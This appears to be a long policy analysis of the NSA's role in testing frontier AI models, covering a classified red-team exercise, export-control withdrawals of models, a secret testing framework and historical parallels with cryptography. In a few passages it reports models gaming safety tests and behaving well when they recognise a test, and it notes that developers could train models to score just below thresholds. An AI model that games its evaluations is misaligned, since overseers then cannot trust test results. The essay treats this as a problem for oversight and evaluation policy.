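The exercise almost certainly took place, since Senator Warner described it on the record and officials confirmed it even while correcting him. His account of the result is much less certain because it rests on his memory of a conversation, and the only people to comment on it since have contradicted it, though they spoke anonymously and may be the same person. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The public accounts don't include how many systems the testers examined or how serious the flaws were.

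The exercise is also better evidence of the model's skill than of the agency's. The NSA and its partners provided access to secret networks, which no company could have tested alone, and presumably people who could tell a real flaw from a false alarm. Anthropic provided the tool that found the flaws, though other companies' tools might have done as well. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good".

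### Money, chips and the agency's own use of the models

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA had already spent billions of dollars on AI. Testing accounts for only part of this total, which also includes weapons that need less human control and checks on whether hostile AI systems could get into military networks or crack nuclear codes.

A secret $9 billion request for advanced chips suggests that the spy agencies were behind on AI. The White House had approved the request by May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report. The classified networks lacked the Nvidia chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed, so the CIA and the NSA could not test or use those versions there. Congress still had to approve the money, and the administration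 was redirecting $800 million in the meantime. The report relied on unnamed current and former officials. A White House spokesman dismissed "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but declined to discuss the shortage.

In 1979 Kahn thought the NSA's computers were among the biggest and fastest anywhere, but in the spring of 2026 the agency could not run one of the best-known commercial AI models on its secure network.

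The NSA was also using Anthropic's models only by special permission. The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to relax limits on military use of its models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, from two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview anyway. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorized the agency to continue. By May, officials were finishing a contract that would keep the model away from Americans' data. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA.

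The NSA wanted Mythos for attack as well as defense. Defense One, citing *New York Times* reporting, says the agency evaluated how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A recently departed senior official told the *Times* that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

This gives the agency a conflict of interest much like the one it has over ciphers. Rudd decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered, and he also runs the military's Cyber Command and the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks. A model that finds unknown flaws is most valuable to those organizations before defenders can use it to fix them. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used early access to exploit such flaws, but the order does not prohibit it.

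"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August. His on-the-record remark is the best-sourced statement about the agency's access, but also the least specific. He did not say which companies were in the discussions, which models the NSA was using, or whether anyone had given it an unreleased one. His remark also implies that the agency did not yet have all the access it wanted.

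### Reports that the government has held models back

On 6 December, VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several". He compared this to a secret system of regulation. He gave no source for these statements and named no models or dates. Constantin (2026) repeated the statements for The Next Web in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* and noted that the site had not verified them.

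These claims have the weakest sourcing of any described here. They deserve some weight, because the companies had confirmed another part of VandeHei's story, the cryptographic discoveries, the day before. But he credits the NSA only with slowing models. He says "the administration" turned them back, and it could have done so for reasons unrelated to any test.

Two public cases might account for some of the "several". In one, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. In the other, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this decision to pressure from the administration. OpenAI released the models publicly in July. VandeHei may have meant mainly these two cases, but if he meant others, the government has been stopping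 models without telling anyone outside the companies.

VandeHei also called the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models by attacking them. This claim is hard to reconcile with CAISI's two years of testing, unless he meant only tests that require secret knowledge of hacking.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos 5, to the public only days earlier. To comply, the company switched off both models for all customers. The restriction resembled the arms regulations of the 1970s, which treated some talks on ciphers as exports.

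The government acted because of what Finley describes as a potential security issue. Anthropic said the concern did not justify the response. The specialists who doubted that Mythos was unique asked the government to reverse the decision. They argued that it was dangerous to take away good defensive tools "without a good reason" while adversaries were advancing. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic".

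It also hurt the NSA. Defense One, citing two anonymous sources, reported that some of the agency's analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. The official who spoke to *The Economist*'s editor said that the agency's red teams also lost access, because their permission came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for sharing Mythos with selected defenders. If the NSA had been directing the decision, it would probably have protected its own access first. The models returned on 1 July.

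The withdrawal therefore rested on legal power. To have technical standing, the government would have needed Anthropic or outside experts to accept that it understood the danger at least as well as they did, but both publicly disagreed with it. Officials may have had classified evidence that would have persuaded these critics, but a government can't gain standing with people by relying on evidence they haven't seen, as the NSA had learned when it tried to defend the S-boxes of DES.

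The government's power also came from outside the June order. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That may be right about the order, but export controls gave the administration another way to take a model off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the testing framework "voluntary" in name only. The timing of OpenAI's decision supports this. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced its rival to shut off two models, so it had seen what could happen to a company that released a model first.

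### A civilian tester in Britain

Britain gave the job of testing frontier models to a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025.

The institute hired openly from AI companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Other researchers can judge the institute's staff by their papers, which they can't do with the NSA's anonymous testers. Like CAISI, the institute has relied on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models.

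The two differ most clearly in what they publish. In November 2024 the British institute and CAISI's predecessor released a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held up. A report on OpenAI's o1 followed a month later. The British institute has also released Inspect, its testing software, so outsiders can repeat or criticize its methods. The NSA has published no comparable report on a named model.

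This doesn't prove that the British testers are better. The NSA may know more about hacking than anyone at the institute and be unable to show it without revealing its methods. But a company that disputes a published result can point to the step it thinks is wrong, and others can judge who is right.

The institute is not entirely separate from the intelligence world. Britain's intelligence services reportedly have access to Mythos through the institute, according to Developments Today's *NSA Access Raises Policy Questions*, a secondhand account. If that is correct, spy agencies can get early access to models without controlling the tests.

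### The lawsuit over the framework

The White House completed its voluntary framework around the beginning of August but still had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group asked for the text, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse, apparently the one the June order created for finding and repairing software flaws.

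Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that the government's first response was 132 pages that revealed very little. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The accompanying index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

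In the index, the government justifies withholding the framework only by citing three exemptions in the act. Exemption 1 protects information that is properly classified for national security. Exemption 3 protects information that another law requires to be kept secret. Exemption 5 protects privileged communications inside the government, such as advice to officials before they make a decision, so it fits poorly with a finished framework that companies are supposed to follow.

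The case for secrecy is stronger for the tests themselves. A published set of hacking problems could end up in the data used to train the next model, which would then score well without being more capable. A developer could also use the problems to train a model to score just below the threshold. Publication could reveal which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, and perhaps which ones it uses. The order promises developers confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property, and they might not hand over unreleased models without those protections.

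None of this explains why the public can't read the terms on which companies take part. Those terms matter most when a company is out of favor with the government. The government withdrew Anthropic's models while the company was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the dispute influenced the decision, or whether a rival's model with the same abilities would have been treated the same way. The James Madison Institute warned in May that any such checkpoint would "inevitably become a tool of political power", whatever its designers intended.

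Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models have reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside has both the expertise and the authority to check the result. It proposes using federally funded research centers, nonprofits that work mainly for the government, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

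Such assessors would be independent of the developers but less independent of the NSA. One of the centers the federation suggests belongs to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which ran the agency's research center in Princeton. The assessors' findings would presumably stay classified too. The public would then rely on the panel's word, as it did when five experts vouched for Skipjack, although a good panel could still find errors the agency missed.

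The federation's second proposal is that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This requires less secrecy, because an attacker could not learn from the criteria how the NSA tests a model. A hospital network or a small utility could then find out whether it qualified for early access and, if not, what it would have to change.

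## What the state's lead depended on and whether AI offers the same conditions

The NSA had earned its reputation in cryptography before it became involved in AI testing. The known leads that the NSA and GCHQ held in cryptography varied greatly in how long they lasted and in the disadvantages of keeping them secret.

| What the agency knew | Length of the lead | Who closed it | What secrecy cost |
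|---|---|---|---|
| How to score evidence step by step (Bletchley Park, 1940–41) | Two years at most | George Barnard, a statistician at another ministry | Turing's report stayed secret until 2012, decades after it could have helped anyone |
| How to estimate the frequency of unseen items (Bletchley Park) | About 12 years | Jack Good, an insider who published it | Statisticians went without the method until 1953 |
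| How to build large electronic digital machines (Colossus, 1944) | Two years | The builders of ENIAC | The engineers got no public credit for three decades |
| Differential cryptanalysis (NSA and IBM, by 1974) | 14 to 16 years | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir | Other designers published ciphers that the attack broke |
| That public-key cryptography was possible (GCHQ, 1970) | 6 years 5 months | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman | A weapons specialist who needed it read about it in a magazine |
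| A working method like RSA (GCHQ, 1973) | 3 years 4 months | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman | GCHQ never used its discovery and missed digital signatures |
| A flaw in SHA (NSA, 1994) | 3 to 4 years | Xiaoyun Wang, then Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux | Little, because the NSA announced the flaw and corrected it |
| The backdoor in Dual_EC (NSA) | About two years | Researchers at Certicom | Many cryptographers stopped trusting NSA designs |
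| Flame's forged certificate (an unidentified state, by 2010) | Probably three years at most | Marc Stevens and colleagues | Unknown |

No known lead that began after 1980 lasted much more than four years. The weakness that AI companies reported in 2026 would be an exception if the NSA had known of it since 2015, but nobody outside the agency can show that it did. The length of a lead had little to do with the harm it did. Dual_EC gave the NSA one of its shortest leads but damaged trust the most, because the agency appears to have used it against people who relied on its advice.

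During each of the state's longer leads, governments were almost the only customers for cryptography and had intercepted traffic to learn from. Their specialists tended to stay for a whole career, needed fairly modest equipment, and had few rivals outside government.

### Customers and money

Governments were almost the only customers for ciphers, so they employed most of the people who understood them. Once banks wanted ciphers too, IBM matched or nearly matched the NSA on differential cryptanalysis.

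AI already has a mass market. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) puts the 2025 AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion and reports a forecast of $650 billion for 2026. For fiscal year 2027, the US government requested $81.9 billion for its national intelligence program (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026) and another $50 billion for military intelligence (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*). The four companies' forecast spending is about five times the two requests combined, and the intelligence budgets also have to cover satellites, spies and linguists.

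The NSA could once influence the computer industry through its purchases, as it did when it ordered the Harvest computer from IBM. It has much less influence over AI companies. The spy agencies' request for $9 billion of advanced chips was large by their standards, but Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

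### Who has the data

Bletchley Park had German messages that no company had. In AI, the companies have the equivalent material. They keep records of their training runs, including failed ones, and can see what their users ask for. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes a "widening asymmetry" in which the companies increasingly learn what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare.

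Agencies have secret intelligence about foreign hackers, but companies have their own threat data. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told a House subcommittee in June that her team protects users by building "the most complete threat picture" it can (Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). She was describing her employer's work, so the phrase is partly advertising. But Google sees attacks on its products and customers that no agency sees in full, while the NSA can watch some attackers from inside the attackers' networks.

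### Staff and pay

When GCHQ hired Clifford Cocks, few employers outside government wanted a number theorist to work on ciphers. An AI researcher today has many more offers. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that this average is the highest of any technology startup in history. Federal pay scales stop at about $250,000, which the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls a fraction of what industry offers even to median AI talent.

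The government has made some exceptions. *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals*, from the federal personnel office (OPM), announced basic pay of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts. But the program is mainly meant to attract people from the investment industry, and AI researchers would have to compete with them for the posts.

LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) concludes that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive for federal budgets and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. The pay ceilings are the stronger reason. At $1.5 million each, 300 specialists would cost $450 million a year, which Congress could afford because it is only about a third of one percent of the two intelligence budget requests. Justifying those salaries to the NSA's other mathematicians, who would earn a sixth as much, would be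 harder.

The NSA had about 39,000 civilian and military employees, according to a 2024 Maryland state document. Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025), which cites the document, reports that the agency had shed about 2,000 people. The public doesn't know how many NSA employees have ever trained a large model, so the size of the staff is a poor guide to the agency's expertise in AI.

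### Equipment and rivals

GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography without special equipment, and a telephone research station built Colossus. Nobody can learn to train a frontier model that cheaply. The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

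Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs for its released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research. A competitor that learned which methods worked could therefore copy the result for much less. A government with access to the companies' methods could save money the same way, but it would only reproduce what the companies had already built, and by then they would be working on newer models.

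Epoch measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Capacity in H100 equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
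| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The largest AI machine planned for the US national laboratories, Solstice, will have 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Even if each chip did the work of three H100s, Solstice would have about half the capacity of the smallest developer in the table and a sixth of OpenAI's. The companies are still expanding. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

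The state also has far more outside rivals in AI than the few hundred hobbyists Kahn described. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a single letter about automated AI research, according to a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

None of the old conditions holds for building frontier models. But an agency that could never train a leading model might still become very good at finding out what one can do, because testing requires a finished model, skilled attackers and far fewer chips than the developer used.

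### What only a state has

Companies can't buy some of the secret knowledge needed to evaluate AI models. Only people with clearances can judge whether a model's advice on designing a nuclear weapon is correct, because the right answer is secret. They are also the only people who can assess a model that attacks a classified network or reproduces a hacking method that so far only intelligence agencies know.

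States also have legal powers to block exports, demand records and prosecute people who leak them. These powers are useful even to a government with little expertise, but they don't increase its expertise.

Governments also have buildings and networks designed to keep out other governments. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* warns that models still in testing are especially attractive targets for Chinese theft and sabotage. The NSA has long experience breaking into well-defended networks, so it should know where a company's defenses are likely to fail. A company can accept the agency's help with security without giving it a say over which models the company releases.

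### Training models inside government

A government that wanted the deepest expertise would build frontier models itself. Its staff would see which methods fail, how abilities appear during training, and which warning signs disappear before a model is finished. They could judge a company's explanation from experience.

The closest American program is the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department has led since November 2025. It connects 17 national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data. The order that created it called it comparable to the Manhattan Project. But an article in the journal of the Alexander Hamilton Society points out that it has no mechanism for using the private sector's ability to scale up.

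Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons can mislead, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that they are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that the atomic bomb, unlike AI, had no commercial market, so companies were not competing to hire the physicists who built it.

Others propose taking over existing companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Either plan would give the government the companies' methods and any researchers who stayed, but not necessarily the computers, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies.

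The government could also leave the companies in private hands and take control of the chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A literal reading of the act might allow a government project to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. The paper acknowledges that experts dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

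A government project would at first depend on the companies for people, methods and machines, but less so as it grew. If a security agency ran it, it would also damage openness more than any other option. Researchers could not publish without permission, and outsiders would have no model to test. The government would be judging its own product, so a failure could stay secret for as long as those of codebreaking agencies have. A civilian laboratory could publish far more, as proposed in the plan for democratic control, but it would face constant pressure to classify anything a rival country could use.

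People also disagree about the economics of public AI. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator argues in a proposal that it would increase innovation, since federal programs have often driven new technology. In response to part of the proposal, Lockwood points out in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that AI companies, unlike public utilities, have foreign competitors that can move faster. Both can be right, because governments have often funded early research well but been worse at keeping up with a fast commercial market.

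### Testing the companies' models

Testing shows what the tested model can do, but it reveals much less about why the model behaves as it does or what the next one will be able to do. Testing may still be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether a model can break into a power company's network.

Testers depend on AI companies for access to their models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes short testing periods, limited access and models that game the tests. One interviewee said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." A government is freer than a small nonprofit to annoy a company, but only if it has another way to get the model.

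Open-weight models are an exception. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends leaving them out of the voluntary tests on the grounds that they have different life cycles and security properties from closed models. Once they are released, the NSA can test them without anyone's permission, but by then it is too late to stop a dangerous one from spreading.

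The civilian testers at CAISI have very little money. NIST plans to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, according to its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). The Institute for Progress estimated that even a minimal version of the center needs $26 million a year, and Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of a bill to write the center into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending about $28 million on computing every six hours.

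Testing interferes least with the companies' own research, because they remain free to publish it. Outsiders can check the tester's work if the tester publishes it, as the British institute does. An agency could also keep only its test problems secret and publish its criteria, its error rates on old models and the number of models it has held back.

### Buying access and borrowing staff

An agency that can't hire enough experts can borrow them. The federal personnel office allows people in some programs to take leave from a private employer, work full time for the government and keep the deferred pay their employer owes them. LawAI recommends preparing to bring in outside experts quickly in a crisis, when ordinary hiring, which takes months, would be too slow. It also found that most relevant expertise is outside government, at universities, nonprofits and AI companies and among independent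 researchers.

Borrowed experts bring current knowledge of how companies train and test their models, which is hard to get from documents. But their knowledge goes out of date, and the state loses most of it when they leave unless they have trained permanent staff. At GCHQ's Heilbronn Institute, academics can stay current because they spend only half their time on the agency's problems.

This approach makes the government depend heavily on the companies. A researcher on leave from OpenAI who still owns its stock would gain if the government restricted Anthropic. Agencies would therefore have to keep borrowed staff away from decisions about their employers and their employers' rivals. Because there are only five or so leading developers, this could exclude borrowed staff from most important decisions.

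An agency that buys access to a model depends on others to keep it available. The NSA's analysts lost Mythos 5 when another part of the government took it off the market, and a supplier could also withdraw a model, change it or raise its price. The agency would learn to use the model well without learning how it works.

The loss of openness is easy to miss because no single contract looks like a restriction on research. Researchers on loan from companies who see classified work normally accept lifelong limits on what they can publish, and these sometimes cover their later work. The public may not know who they are, what they advised or which company they will return to.

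### Compelling disclosure

A law could require companies to hand over safety tests, incident reports or descriptions of how they trained a model. Companies would then have less control over what the government sees, but they would still produce the information. Disclosure therefore gives the government little expertise by itself, though it makes the experts it already has much more useful.

The president's power to impose such a duty without Congress is disputed, and the next administration might not keep a rule that depends on its predecessor's reading of an old law. Disclosure rules also cannot cover what nobody has written down, and Hellman saw the same weakness in the NSA's review of papers.

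The effect on openness depends on who receives the information. Outsiders would know more than they do now if companies had to publish their incident reports, but less if companies had to give the NSA a first look at discoveries and wait for permission. The agency's proposals for AI cryptography research are of the second kind. Reuters, in a story reprinted by Geo News, describes a clearance requirement as potentially the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. A statute would at least allow more public accountability than an informal arrangement, because people could read it and challenge it in court.

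### The argument for a security agency

Supporters of a large role for the NSA mainly argue that the need is urgent. VandeHei believes no other federal agency could handle an unexpected encryption crisis, and he calls the government's recent conduct "smart, proactive thinking". He also thinks the NSA's hidden role helps explain why President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Task Force.

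The argument is strongest where the danger itself is secret. The NSA already has classified intelligence, secure rooms and staff who specialize in breaking into networks. A civilian agency would need years to assemble all three, while a model that can find thousands of flaws may be only months away from release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, add that testing need not conflict with speed. They write that American dominance in AI will also require breakthroughs in understanding and securing the models, although people used to treat government oversight of testing as an obstacle to progress.

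But part of this case is circular. Civilian testers lack people and computers partly because Congress has given them so little money. The $100 million that Obernolte suggests is less than a tenth of one percent of the two intelligence requests. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues for a technical agency by citing several risks, including biological weapons, persuasive disinformation and hacking, and the NSA's experience is relevant mainly to hacking.

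### The argument against one

Mingyan Liu's critique for the Federation of American Scientists concerns the NSA director's role in both writing the standard and judging by it. An error in the standard would carry into every verdict, and the agency's interest in foreign networks gives it a motive to leave some flaws unreported.

Another critic, Carvao, accepts the core argument for testing models before release but doubts the process. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* notes that the administration spent much of a year dismantling the previous safety system, then began rebuilding part of it under pressure. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that government vetting won't solve the safety problem at all.

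The NSA could test AI models for hacking ability and advise a civilian body, which would make the final decision. This division is sensible, but the civilian body would need enough specialists of its own to repeat at least some of the NSA's tests. NIST had the final decision on Dual_EC, and approved it because it lacked the expertise to challenge the NSA. Without its own specialists, the civilian body would also leave the decision to the NSA in practice, and would take the blame for the NSA's mistakes.

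### Answers that nobody can check

A cryptanalytic discovery is usually easy to verify. Anyone can run two colliding files through a hash function and see that the fingerprints match. Even when an agency kept its reasons secret, as with the S-boxes of DES, outsiders could eventually test the result. Many judgments about AI are harder to verify. No calculation can confirm an agency's conclusion that a model won't deceive its operators next year, and a model may behave well in a test because it has recognized the test. Secret expertise is therefore harder to trust in AI, where even experts who work openly can't settle their disagreements.

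Testing an AI model is partly like testing a cipher. Cryptographers can prove that a cipher is broken by breaking it, but they usually can't prove that it is safe. They trust AES because many capable people have attacked it in public and failed. AI testers can also prove some dangers directly, for example by having a model break into a test network, but they have the same trouble proving safety. They have the added problem that a model's behavior can change with its instructions, its tools or further training.

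The NSA's claims are therefore most credible when it reports a specific danger that others can reproduce, and least credible when it declares a model safe or withholds one without explaining why. Letting independent teams attack the same model would help in both cases, though it would not match the decades of public testing AES has had.

### Why other countries might not believe the results

The problem is worse across borders. A foreign government would remember that the NSA spies on it if the agency declared an American model safe, and Chinese officials would suspect a commercial motive if it declared a Chinese model dangerous. The delegates who voted against Simon and Speck could examine the ciphers and still didn't trust the designers. A classified AI test would give foreign officials less to examine.

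Close allies are better placed, since the NSA and GCHQ have shared secrets for decades. That sharing helps Britain but not India or Brazil, and it can't support an agreement with China. The employees who signed the July letter wanted the US government to be able to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Any such agreement would need evidence that every party could inspect. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification, so that each would have experts who could take part in a test instead of reading another country's conclusion.

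A government can sometimes persuade others by what it does, as the United States did by trusting AES with its top secret data. A government that ran a model on its most sensitive networks would give others some reason to believe it thought the model was safe. Others could learn little from a decision to block a model, because the government might do that to prevent harm, to protect an intelligence method or to favor a domestic company.
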